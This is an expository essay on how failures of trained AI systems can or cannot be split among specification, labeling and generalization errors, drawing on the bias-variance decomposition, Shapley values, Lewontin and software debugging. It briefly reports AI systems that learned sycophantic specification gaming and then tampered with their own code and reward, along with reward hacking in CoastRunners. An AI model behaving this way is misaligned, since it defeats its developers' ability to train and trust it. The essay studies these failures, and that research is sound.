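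CoinRun shows that whether a training choice counts as an error depends on its purpose. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the original training levels, so changing the rewards within those levels could hardly have taught the agent to prefer the coin to that end. Moving the coin in a few levels did teach it, so the choice of levels was a cause of the failure. But Langosco and colleagues chose the original levels to study whether an agent would learn the wrong goal, and for that purpose the levels were fine. If a company had trained the same agent in the same way to build a coin-collecting robot for customers, the choice of levels would have been a mistake.

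An error can also have no effect. If the company's principle contains a bad clause about tax advice and no labeler ever applies it, the specification is wrong, but the clause has nothing to do with the ice cubes. So even with a complete list of the errors in a training process, the company wouldn't know which of them had caused a particular failure.

### What a failed prediction rules out

The argument may seem convincing because it is often hard to tell from a failure what went wrong. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Physicists derive every prediction from a hypothesis together with other theories and assumptions about their instruments. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of these is false, but not which one.

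The company relied on three assumptions when it released its assistant:

- The principle expresses what the company wants.
- The labels apply the principle correctly.
- The assistant extends the labels correctly to new conversations.

If all three assumptions were true, the assistant would have warned the man about the ice cubes. It didn't, so at least one is false. That leaves seven possible combinations, and all three are false in only one of them. Someone who concludes from the conversation that everything was wrong has ruled out the other six without evidence.

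Astronomers faced a similar choice in the nineteenth century. Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, so they inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury didn't move as predicted either, so they looked for another unknown planet, but there was none. Newton's theory was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity explained the motion. The first observations of each planet weren't enough to tell whether the theory or the list of planets was wrong. It would still have been a mistake to say that both were wrong in both cases, or that a missing planet and a false theory were the same problem.

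Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer a disease from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece. The company is between the two. It can't read the assistant's rule directly from its network, but it can check the labels against the principle and ask whether the principle covers what it wants. These checks can rule out some of the seven possibilities, even if more than one remains.

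Some failures may have no definite classification as outer or inner misalignment. In the pull-request story, perhaps no fact about the programmers determines whether they were rewarding good code or merged code, because they never imagined a case where code was one but not the other. This limits how well we can classify the failure, but it doesn't mean the failure is both kinds at once. It is also still clear from the story whether the programmers judged the training examples correctly.

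### False, trivial or true of some failures

Whether step 3 is true depends on what it means for a failure to "be" an error. If it means only that the specification, the labels and the learner all influenced the result, step 3 is true of the supportive assistant and of almost any system trained that way. But all three also influence the assistant's good advice, so step 3 in this sense doesn't distinguish failures from successes.

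If step 3 means that all three parts fell short of their standards, it is false as a general claim. CoinRun's agent learned the wrong goal from correct rewards, and in CoastRunners only the reward was wrong. By the definitions above, a system can't make a generalization error about examples that labelers judged incorrectly, so a labeling error and a generalization error in the same failure must concern different examples.

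Some failures combine several errors. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems were trained in environments that rewarded minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and change their reward. Shah and colleagues attribute this to both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The flawed rewards taught the systems to game their objectives in small ways, and the systems extended this to much worse behavior.

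The supportive assistant could make all three errors in a single failure. Its principle might not cover conflicts between kindness and honesty that matter to the company. Labelers might have approved school essays containing false dates. The training data might also have included some correctly labeled warnings about bad investments, which the assistant failed to extend to ice cubes. These would still be three different errors, because the company could correct the essay labels and still have an incomplete principle, or complete the principle and still have an assistant that doesn't apply the lesson about investments.

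## What the bias-variance decomposition shows about separating errors

Statisticians routinely divide a system's error into bias, variance and noise, which add up exactly to the total. These parts don't correspond to specification, labeling and generalization errors, so a company can't use them to calculate how much each of those errors contributed to its assistant's bad advice. But research on the decomposition helps explain how a failure can have several distinct causes and still have no natural division among them.

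### How the decomposition works

Suppose the company also has its assistant score business plans from 0 to 10, and the right score for the ice-cube plan is 2. The company trains the assistant four times, with different data and random seeds each time, and the four versions give the plan 4, 5, 7 and 8. For simplicity, assume these are the only versions training could produce and they are equally likely.

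The average score is 6, so the bias is 4. The scores differ from their average by −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the variance, which is the mean squared difference, is 2.5. The four squared errors are 4, 9, 25 and 36. Their mean is 18.5, which is the squared bias of 16 plus the variance of 2.5.

To see why this always works, let f be the right score, p the score from one version, and m the average score over all versions. The company tests each version against a recorded score y, which may also be slightly wrong, so y = f + e. The error e is random, averages zero and is unrelated to p. Then

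p − y = (m − f) + (p − m) − e.

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three products. The products all average zero, because p − m and e both average zero and are unrelated to each other. What remains is

E[(p − y)²] = (m − f)² + E[(p − m)²] + E[e²],

where E means the average. In words, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise. If the recorded score for the ice-cube plan is equally often 1 and 3, the noise is 1 and the total rises to 19.5.

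### Where the match with value failures breaks down

Bias, noise and variance do not correspond to specification, labeling and generalization errors, respectively. Bias seems similar to specification error because a biased system is consistently off target. Noise seems similar to labeling error, and variance to generalization error, because variance reflects what each version of the system happened to learn from its examples.

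*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that bias can't be measured without a target. If the company's scoring guide wrongly makes 6 the correct score for hopeless plans, the company will find no bias when it tests its assistant against that guide. The decomposition can reveal a specification error only if someone already has a better target than the specification.

The noise term covers only random errors in the test labels. Random errors in the training labels change what each version learns, so they add to the variance. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, assume random errors in the training labels and none in the test labels, so their total error has no noise term even though some training labels are wrong. If labelers systematically score hopeless plans too high, the mistake shows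 up as bias when someone else supplies the test labels, but goes undetected when the same labelers supply them.

Generalization errors can add to either bias or variance. If an agent runs past the coin no matter how many times it is retrained, its error is bias. The disagreement among copies of BERT about swapped sentences was variance.

| Error | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Bias, if the test uses the right target; otherwise nowhere |
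| Random slips in training labels | Variance |
| Random slips in test labels | Noise |
| Systematic labeling error | Bias, if the test labels are right; nowhere, if they share the error |
| Wrong generalization in every version | Bias |
| Wrong generalization in some versions | Bias and variance |

The terms are also averages over repeated training, but the man with the ice cubes got one answer from one version. If that version scored his plan at 7, its squared error is 25. The squared bias is 16 and this version's squared difference from the average is 1, which add up to 17. The remaining 8 comes from one of the products, which cancel out over all four versions but not in any one of them. The version that scored the plan at 4 has a squared error of only 4, which is less than the squared bias.

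The split between bias and variance also depends on which sources of randomness one averages over. Adlam and Pennington describe an approach that averages over errors in the training labels but not over the choice of examples or the starting weights. Variation due to examples or weights then counts as bias. In the networks they study, bias in this sense rises sharply at a certain network size, but when they average over all the sources of randomness, the bias only shrinks as the network grows.

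There is no single agreed formula for other ways of scoring errors. Hägele and colleagues cite six proposals for answers that are either right or wrong. For example, suppose 60 percent of versions praise the ice-cube plan and 40 percent warn the man. If praise counts as 1 and a warning as 0, the average answer is 0.6, and the error rate of 0.6 splits into a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.24. Another definition compares each version with the most common answer, which is praise. Praise is wrong, so the bias is 1. The 40 percent who give a different answer are right, so the variance of 0.4 reduces the error, and 1 − 0.4 again makes 0.6. Both calculations are correct, but they attribute different amounts of the error to bias.

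### One spike with two explanations

Researchers have also asked how much of the variance comes from the training data and how much from the random starting weights. They wanted to know which of the two causes the spike in double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as a network gets larger, spikes at about the size where the network can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again.

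The four versions of the assistant illustrate the difficulty. Say they came from two datasets and two random seeds.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Dataset B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

The law of total variance lets us split the variance of 2.5 by dataset first. Both datasets have an average score of 6, so the variance between them is 0. All 2.5 is within the datasets, where only the seed differs, so the seed seems to be responsible for all of the variance.

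The answer changes if we start with the seeds. Their averages, 5.5 and 6.5, have a variance of 0.25. The remaining 2.25 comes from differences within each seed, where only the dataset varies, so the data now seem to account for 90 percent of the variance.

Adlam and Pennington found the same ambiguity in the spike. Earlier researchers had measured the variance from the data first and called the rest "variance due to optimization", which would make optimization the cause of the spike. Adlam and Pennington showed that measuring the variance from the starting weights first would instead have attributed the spike to the sampling of the data. Both calculations follow the same valid rule, and in both the spike is in the variance left over.

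Their solution is to give the ambiguous part its own term. With P for the starting weights (the network's initial parameters), D for the training data and V for variance, the interaction term is

V_PD = V(E[p | P, D]) − V(E[p | P]) − V(E[p | D]),

averaged over test cases. The first term is the variance that the weights and the data explain together. The formula then subtracts what each explains alone. For the assistant, this is 2.5 − 0.25 − 0 = 2.25, so nearly all the variance belongs to the data and the seed jointly. Adlam and Pennington prove that only one division of the variance treats all sources alike and also makes the parts for any group of sources add up to what that group explains. In that division, the spike belongs entirely to interactions.

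Removing either source of variation therefore removes the spike. Averaging the predictions of k networks trained on the same data from different starting weights divides both the variance due to the weights alone and the interaction by k. Averaging over k different datasets also divides the interaction by k. In the table, averaging over the two seeds gives 6 for both datasets, so no variance remains, and averaging over the two datasets leaves a variance of only 0.25.

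Adlam and Pennington then separate the effect of the choice of examples from the effect of random errors in their labels. The spike occurs even when every label is correct, but label errors make it larger. In their model, label errors affect the variance only in combination with the choice of examples, or with both that choice and the starting weights. This makes intuitive sense, because a label error affects training through the example it falls on.

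Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, reached similar results independently, using different mathematics and a different kind of starting weights. They split the variance among label errors, examples and starting weights in several orders. When they removed the variance related to label errors first and the examples second, the examples dominated over much of the range they studied. When they took the starting weights second instead, the weights dominated. The results differ because the variance from the interaction between examples and weights is counted toward whichever of the two comes first.

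These theorems apply to very simple networks with two layers, where the first keeps its random weights and only the second learns. The results hold in the limit as the network and the dataset grow together. Lin and Dobriban also checked their predictions in simulations and on superconductor data. Neither paper covers language models trained on human preferences, and both assume a known function that the network should learn, so specification errors can't arise in them. Only the logic carries over. If two sources of error interact, splitting the total in sequence can attribute their joint effect to either one.

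### Dividing an 18-point improvement

The same thing can happen with repairs. In a hypothetical test, the supportive assistant gives bad advice in 20 percent of conversations. The company tries correcting the labels, adding a wider range of training situations, and doing both.

| Training | Bad advice |
|---|---|
| Original labels and situations | 20% |
| Better labels only | 2% |
| Wider situations only | 2% |
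| Both | 2% |

An assistant could give dishonest advice about a business plan if labelers had approved flattering replies to essays and the training data contained nothing about money. With correct essay labels, it might learn to be honest in general and apply this to business plans. With examples about business plans, it could learn to be honest about them directly, whatever it had learned from the essays. It gives the worst advice only when it lacks both correct essay labels and examples about business plans.

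Whether the company corrects the labels or widens the range of situations first, the first repair lowers the failure rate by 18 percentage points and the second has no further effect. An engineer who reports that labels caused 90 percent of the failures and a colleague who attributes the same share to missing situations could therefore both be describing their experiments accurately.

We can calculate the interaction by treating the bad labels and the narrow situations as faults. The failure rate is 20 percent with both faults, 2 percent with either one, and 2 percent with neither. The part that requires both is

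20 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 18 points.

Neither fault does any harm alone, so all 18 points come from their interaction. The last 2 percent is unexplained, since neither repair affects it, and might come from a gap in the principle or from something else.

A company that insists on dividing the improvement between the two repairs could use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Better labels add 18 points if they come first and 0 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 9, and the value for a wider range of situations is also 9. These shares add up to the full 18-point improvement and don't depend on which repair the company tried first.

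However, these shares don't predict what a repair will do. Correcting the labels would reduce bad advice from 20 percent to 2 percent, but a manager who reads that labels account for 9 points might expect it to fall only to 11 percent. Very different test results can also produce the same shares.

| Pattern | No repair | Better labels | Wider situations | Both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
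| Either repair is enough | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 9 and 9 |
| Each repair does half | 20% | 11% | 11% | 2% | 9 and 9 |
| Only both together help | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 9 and 9 |

In the top row, the company can choose the cheaper repair. In the middle row, it gets half the benefit from either one, and in the bottom row, it wastes its money unless it does both. The shares alone aren't enough to tell which row applies. The four failure rates are, and the shares can also be calculated from them.

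### Why interacting causes have no natural shares

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave a general argument against such shares. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one of them makes the mortar while his partner does the bricklaying, measuring how much mortar and how much brick went into the wall tells us nothing sensible about who contributed more. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce an event, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of the event each cause produced. He was criticizing the question of how much of a person's height or intelligence comes from genes and how much from the environment.

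Scientists can't say how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes, so they often ask instead how much of the variation in height across a population goes with genetic differences. Lewontin objects that this is a different question and that its answer holds only for the population they studied. If everyone in a population has the same genes for a trait, the genetic share of the variation is zero, however important those genes are. A trait whose variation is entirely genetic may still respond to a simple change in the environment, which is why some inherited metabolic diseases are treatable.

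Likewise, if the company tested the assistant only on conversations about poems, adding situations about money would probably appear to make no difference, and none of the error would be attributed to the missing situations. A different mix of users would change how much of the error is attributed to each source, even if the assistant stayed the same.

Lewontin also warns that eliminating a source of variation can increase the total variation. The scores for the ice-cube plan show how this happens. Over both datasets and both seeds, their variance is 2.5. If the company always uses dataset A, the scores are 4 and 8, and the variance rises to 4. If it always uses dataset B, the scores are 7 and 5, and the variance falls to 1. Knowing how much of the variance is attributed to the data therefore doesn't tell the company whether settling on one dataset will raise or lower the total.

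Lewontin makes one exception: each cause has a definite share if the effects add up, so that changing one cause makes the same difference whatever the state of the other. In the test of the two repairs, this is the pattern where each repair produces half the improvement. But one has to check for additivity over the range that matters, and he notes that studies of a narrow range tend to underestimate interactions.

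Lewontin also distinguishes dividing an event among interacting causes from finding out which of several alternative causes produced it. A doctor may be able to tell whether a disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common genes together with the environment, and he thinks this is worth doing where possible. Similarly, we can sensibly ask whether a wrong label came from a slip or a misreading, even if it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the ice-cube answer came from the labels.

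Lewontin wants to know the outcome for each combination of genes and environment, rather than the share due to each. Biologists call this set of outcomes the norm of reaction. The company's table of four failure rates is a small norm of reaction for labels and situations. It shows what each change would do, without first assigning each a share of the failures.

A defender of shares could reply that a convention can be useful even when no fact determines the right split. Two flatmates may agree to split a heating bill equally, even though no fact about the boiler determines how much of the warmth belongs to each. Similarly, a company could use Shapley values to divide the cost of a failure between its labeling team and its data team, as long as it stated the convention and didn't treat the result as a discovery. Adlam and Pennington also use their division of variance to work out the best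 mix of averaging over datasets and over starting weights for a given amount of computing.

Lewontin accepts part of this reply. He says that analysis of variance can legitimately be used to predict how fast selection will change a population and to reconstruct past selection, but that even these uses need a finer analysis than a simple split between genes and environment. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement that neither genes nor environment can be singled out as the cause of one organism's trait. It allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population, but argues that analysis of variance is a bad way to measure even that. So a company might be able to say that labels matter more than situations across many training runs, but it would need to justify its measure, and it still couldn't say how much of the ice-cube answer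 came from each.

### Bias and variance in the mistakes of AI models

Hägele and colleagues applied the decomposition to AI failures. They asked whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. They treated bias as a sign of consistent failure and variance as a sign of inconsistent failure.

The researchers usually gave a finished model each question at least 30 times, rather than retraining the model many times. They calculated "error-incoherence", the variance as a fraction of the total error. If the four scores for the ice-cube plan were four answers from one model, the squared-error version of this measure would be 2.5 / 18.5, or about 14 percent. The method can't detect differences between training runs, because it uses only one run of each model. A model that learned the wrong lesson because of an unlucky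 seed would repeat its mistake in every answer, which would count as bias.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repaired software, and answered questions designed to reveal worrying attitudes, such as a wish to survive. Open-ended answers to the attitude questions had no clear target, so the researchers measured only their variance. This is a serious limitation for studying values, because questions of value often have no agreed target.

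The clearest finding is that errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually require longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how much reasoning they prompted, doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. But Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at that question's median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were more incoherent after longer reasoning. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may also reason for longer when it is already uncertain of the answer.

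The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

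*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, objects that this technical "incoherence" has little to do with ordinary incoherence. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent, though it rarely goes wrong, and a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. Another reader pointed out that unpredictable behavior is sometimes the best strategy, as in many games, so variance isn't always a sign of confusion.

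The researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. They revised the paper and its accompanying blog post to make clear that they measured only the consistency of errors. They defended the results, including the finding about longer tasks. They also argued that errors were more incoherent at higher levels of intelligence in two of the three settings where they compared intelligence. However, those two were the artificial task with small networks and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, humans, other beings and organizations. In the third, which used real language models on a fixed set of questions, the relationship was mixed.

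RobertM's most relevant objection is that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from what a system tends to pursue. The small networks in the artificial task had a large bias because they couldn't follow the correct path, not because they were pursuing a different goal. A model that consistently picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably lacks the chemistry knowledge to correct it. These are failures of capability, so much of the bias in the study isn't evidence about values.

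Bias also combines misspecification and misgeneralization. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a further split:

bias = BIAS_MESA + BIAS_SPEC.

BIAS_SPEC is the distance between what the designers intended and what the training objective calls for. BIAS_MESA is the distance between what the objective calls for and what the model does on average. The researchers didn't measure the two separately, because they believed their tasks had no meaningful misspecification. That belief is plausible for multiple-choice questions with known answers.

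For the ice-cube plan, the intended score is 2 and the average score is 6, so the bias is 4. If the training objective called for 6, all of the bias would be misspecification. If it called for 3, 1 point would be misspecification and the other 3 would come from how the model learned. The scores are the same in both cases, so sampling more answers could not distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require knowing what the objective calls for in a case that training may not have covered. The pull-request story is hard to classify for the same reason.

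Even someone who knew the objective couldn't split the error cleanly between the two biases. The total error contains the square of their sum, and (1 + 3)² is 16, while 1² + 3² is only 10. The other 6 is twice the product of the two biases, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. A similar product disappeared when we separated bias from variance because one of its factors averaged zero, but these two biases are both fixed. They can also cancel each other. If the objective wrongly called for 6 but the model learned to score 4 points lower than the objective, it would give the right score of 2 on average, and a test of its bias would show no error.

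Variance may be just as mixed. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the incoherence measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Developers can therefore learn from a large variance that a model's errors are inconsistent, but not why.

### Defining each error by assuming the others away

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, separate errors by asking what would remain if training had fewer limits. Using a model's average loss in real use as the objective, they compare four models: the best possible model, the best network of a given design, the network of that design that best fits the training data, and the network that training actually produces.

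With invented losses of 1, 2, 5 and 6 for these models, the calculation is:

| Error | Limit responsible for it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The network's design can't represent the best model | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Estimation | The training data are only a sample of real use | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Optimization | Training doesn't find the network that best fits the data | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The three errors add up to 5, which is how much worse the trained network is than the best possible model. Maier and colleagues attribute misgeneralization to "estimation error", the effect of learning from limited data. They define misspecification separately, as how far the stated objective is from what the developer wants, assuming that training works perfectly and produces the best possible model by that objective.

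This shows how errors can be separable by definition. A system's objective can be good or bad however well the system is trained. Maier and colleagues don't give labeling errors their own term, but the same method would work for them. If the specification said exactly what the company wants, the training data covered every situation, and the learner fit the data perfectly, then anything the system did that the specification forbids would be due to labeling errors.

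The sizes of the errors are less certain than their definitions. The losses in the table add up only because they are subtracted in a fixed order, each subtraction starting where the last one ended. In the estimation step, Maier and colleagues compare only networks of limited design. If they removed that limit first, while the training data were still finite, the estimation error could be much larger, because an unlimited model can fit the same data in endlessly many ways. The order affects how much each source appears to contribute, as it did with the two repairs to the assistant.

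Maier and colleagues also say that none of the three errors can be negative, but the optimization error can be. The network that best fits the training data isn't always the best in real use, and developers sometimes stop training early because a less perfect fit generalizes better. If the trained network in the table had a loss of 4 rather than 6, its optimization error would be −1, because an imperfection in one part of training would have made up for an imperfection in another.

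Even in this framework, Maier and colleagues note that estimation error "can be seen as a second source of misspecification", because finite data express the objective for only some of the situations a system will meet. They treat both kinds of error as reasons to limit how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI, since optimizing hard for an imperfect objective can eventually make a system worse by the developer's own standards. Their argument doesn't depend on which error is larger. To measure the two errors, a company would have to compare its assistant with systems it can't build, such as one that had learned from every conversation it would ever have.

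## How far software debugging is a guide

Programmers can usually build the version of a program they need for comparison. If they suspect a line of code, they change it, rerun the program and see whether the failure is gone. They also distinguish wrong requirements, wrong tests and wrong code, which resemble specification, labeling and generalization errors. A requirement states what the program should do, a test checks whether particular results are correct, and the code determines what happens in cases nobody tested. If programmers can separate these errors, perhaps AI developers can separate theirs too.

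### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system doesn't deliver the service it should. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. If a line in a shop's program adds the delivery charge twice, that line is the fault. When a customer orders a lamp for delivery, the program stores a total that is too high, which is the error. The failure occurs when the shop overcharges her. If all the customers collect their orders in person, the fault stays dormant.

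In debugging terms, a bad principle and a wrong label are both faults, and the assistant's praise for the ice-cube plan is a failure. A bad clause about tax advice that no labeler applies is a dormant fault.

The University of Washington lecture slides *Debugging and delta debugging* define a failure as a violation of the program's specification. By that definition, a program that does exactly what a bad specification requires never fails. Avižienis and colleagues define it by what the system is meant to do, so a program can comply with its written specification and still fail. Such a failure reveals a fault in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that identifying these failures takes judgment and that people may dispute them. A specification can also be at fault for requiring too much. The original specification for a new American air traffic control system allowed 3 seconds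 of complete outage per year, and a later contract allowed 5 minutes.

What an engineer calls a problem can depend on which system they are looking at. Avižienis and colleagues count a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that relies on it. Similarly, a reward model's generalization error becomes a specification error for the language model trained with it.

### Finding the change that broke a program

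An engineer normally starts by reproducing the failure. This can be difficult because, according to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults that remain in large, complex software cause failures only under rare combinations of conditions. But if the engineer can reproduce the failure and an older version of the program worked, they can search the changes made since that version for the cause.

*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) automated this search with an algorithm called delta debugging. The algorithm applies half of the changes to the old version and tests the result, then does the same with the other half. If one half fails, it continues the search there. If both halves pass, the failure must require changes from both, which Zeller calls interference. The algorithm then searches each half while keeping all of the other half applied.

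For example, suppose there are eight changes and the program fails only when it contains both change 3 and change 6.

| Test | Changes applied | Result | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | Pass | |
| 2 | 5–8 | Pass | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | Pass | |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | Fail | |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Fail | Change 3 is needed |
| 6 | 1–4, 5 and 6 | Fail | |
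| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | Pass | Change 6 is needed |

The algorithm finds the pair in seven tests, although eight changes have 256 possible combinations. It is guaranteed to find a minimal set only under certain assumptions, including that adding changes never makes a failure disappear and that the failure doesn't have two independent causes.

Zeller used delta debugging to find out why an update to GDB, a debugger he ran through a graphical interface called DDD, had caused a failure. After the update, the arguments he entered in DDD no longer reached the program he was debugging. The update had changed 178,000 lines, which Zeller's software grouped into 8,721 changes. Rebuilding GDB for each test took about 370 seconds, so trying the changes one at a time would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 48 hours, or 20 hours when it kept related changes together. It traced the failure to one line,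 where GDB's developers had replaced "arguments" with "argument list" in a message, and DDD couldn't parse the new wording.

The new message was good English. One could blame GDB's developers for changing text that another program read, or DDD's developers for relying on the exact words. Zeller reversed the change in GDB, and a later upgrade to DDD made it work with the new message. His search had found the cause of the failure, but deciding who was at fault would require agreement about what DDD was entitled to rely on.

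### Locating a fault by its repair

Engineers often equate a fault with the edit that removes it. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012) even argues that nobody can be sure they have identified a fault until they have proposed a remedy. In *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016) turn this idea into a definition, under which a part of a program is a fault, relative to a specification, if replacing it could make the program correct for more inputs without making it incorrect for any input it already handles correctly.

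Their example is a program that adds numbers from a list whose positions are numbered from 0. The specification asks for the sum of positions 1 to N, but the program adds positions 0 to N − 1. If N is 3 and the list is 5, 1, 2, 4, the right answer is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, but the program returns 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. One repair is to count from 1 to 3 instead of from 0 to 2. Another is to keep counting from 0 to 2 but read the position one higher than the count each time. Either repair alone gives 7, but with both, the program tries to read positions 2, 3 and 4, and the list has no position 4.

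The program contains two faults by Diallo and colleagues' definition, but once either is repaired, the other is no longer a fault. So the fault has no single location, even though the program clearly breaks its specification. The program returns the right answer whenever the first and last numbers in the list are equal, so a programmer who tested it only on such lists would miss the problem. Similarly, no one could tell from an agent's behavior on CoinRun's training levels whether it was seeking the coin or going right.

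Most real programs are less tidy than this. In *The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It*, by Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues, programmers estimated that about half the bugs they fix have several possible solutions. Some engineers in pilot interviews insisted that they had fixed a bug in the only possible way, although even the researchers, as outsiders, could see alternatives. The paper also quotes Endres, who treated each correction as the error in his own earlier study but warned that this wasn't always accurate. When the real error is too deep or too risky to repair, engineers may only work around it. *Where is the Bug and How is It Fixed?* (2017) avoids equating the error with its correction by recording locations, diagnoses and patches for 27 real errors, compiled from hundreds of professional debugging sessions.

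Even with these complications, debugging works well because engineers can read the requirements, tests and code separately, rerun the program with little effort, and usually edit one part without changing the rest.

### Who decides what the right output is

These methods work only if someone can tell a right output from a wrong one. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), call this the test oracle problem. An oracle is any source of that judgment. When automatic oracles aren't adequate, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations and norms. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, says oracles are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision. During training, the supportive assistant's oracles were its labelers.

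Oracles can be unreliable even for code, where one might expect them to be much more reliable than for kindness. OpenAI found serious flaws in two popular sets of programming problems for AI models. In both, a model has to change real software to match a description, and tests that the model can't see then check the result.

Three experts reviewed each of the 500 problems in the first set, SWE-bench Verified, before OpenAI published it in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests, the description or both in 59.4 percent of the 138.

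In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed only in unimportant details. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One set of tests covered three issues with a mathematical function, although the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

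The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems it audited from those a model often failed. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362.

Passing the tests could also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A program can therefore pass because the model has seen the material before, even when the description lacks enough information to solve the problem.

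OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but then audited its 731 public tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation.

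*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because OpenAI also counted a task as broken if incomplete solutions could pass its tests.

The human reviewers in OpenAI's audit often gave one task several labels, either because it had several flaws or because it didn't fit neatly into a category. OpenAI also renamed two categories between the audits. "Narrow tests" became "overly strict tests", which still places the fault in the test. But "wide tests", its name for tests that check for unstated requirements, became "underspecified prompts", which places the fault for the same mismatch in the prompt.

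For the problem with three issues, someone could either add the two missing issues to the description or remove the tests for them. The right repair depends on what the task was supposed to include. But if the model's code met the original description, reviewers can conclude that the code wasn't at fault without deciding whether the description or the tests were wrong.

### What changes when the program is trained

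A company that trains an assistant can also keep separate records of its principle, its labels and its training situations, and compare them as OpenAI's reviewers compared descriptions with tests. But while a programmer can read DDD's code to see why it mishandles the new message, the finished assistant consists of billions of numbers, and no single one contains the rule "praise business plans".

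Asking the assistant the same question again takes little time, so the company can ask about ice cubes a hundred times and count the bad answers. But to find out which training change caused the problem, it may have to repeat the training for each test. Zeller needed about six minutes per test. If a training run takes a week, the seven tests in the table take seven weeks.

One run per combination may not be enough either. The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained on the same examples performed very differently on swapped sentences, so the company could mistake the effect of a random seed for a repair. With five seeds per combination, the seven tests would require 35 training runs. The company could save money by experimenting on a smaller or older model, but that model might react differently from the one it wants to repair. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reacted in opposite ways to the same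 honest programming solutions.

Edits to training also have wider effects than most edits to code. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) summarizes this as "changing anything changes everything". If developers change one input to a model and retrain it, the weight the model gives to all the other inputs can change. Changing the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect. Correcting a label on a school essay might therefore change what the assistant tells someone about a mortgage.

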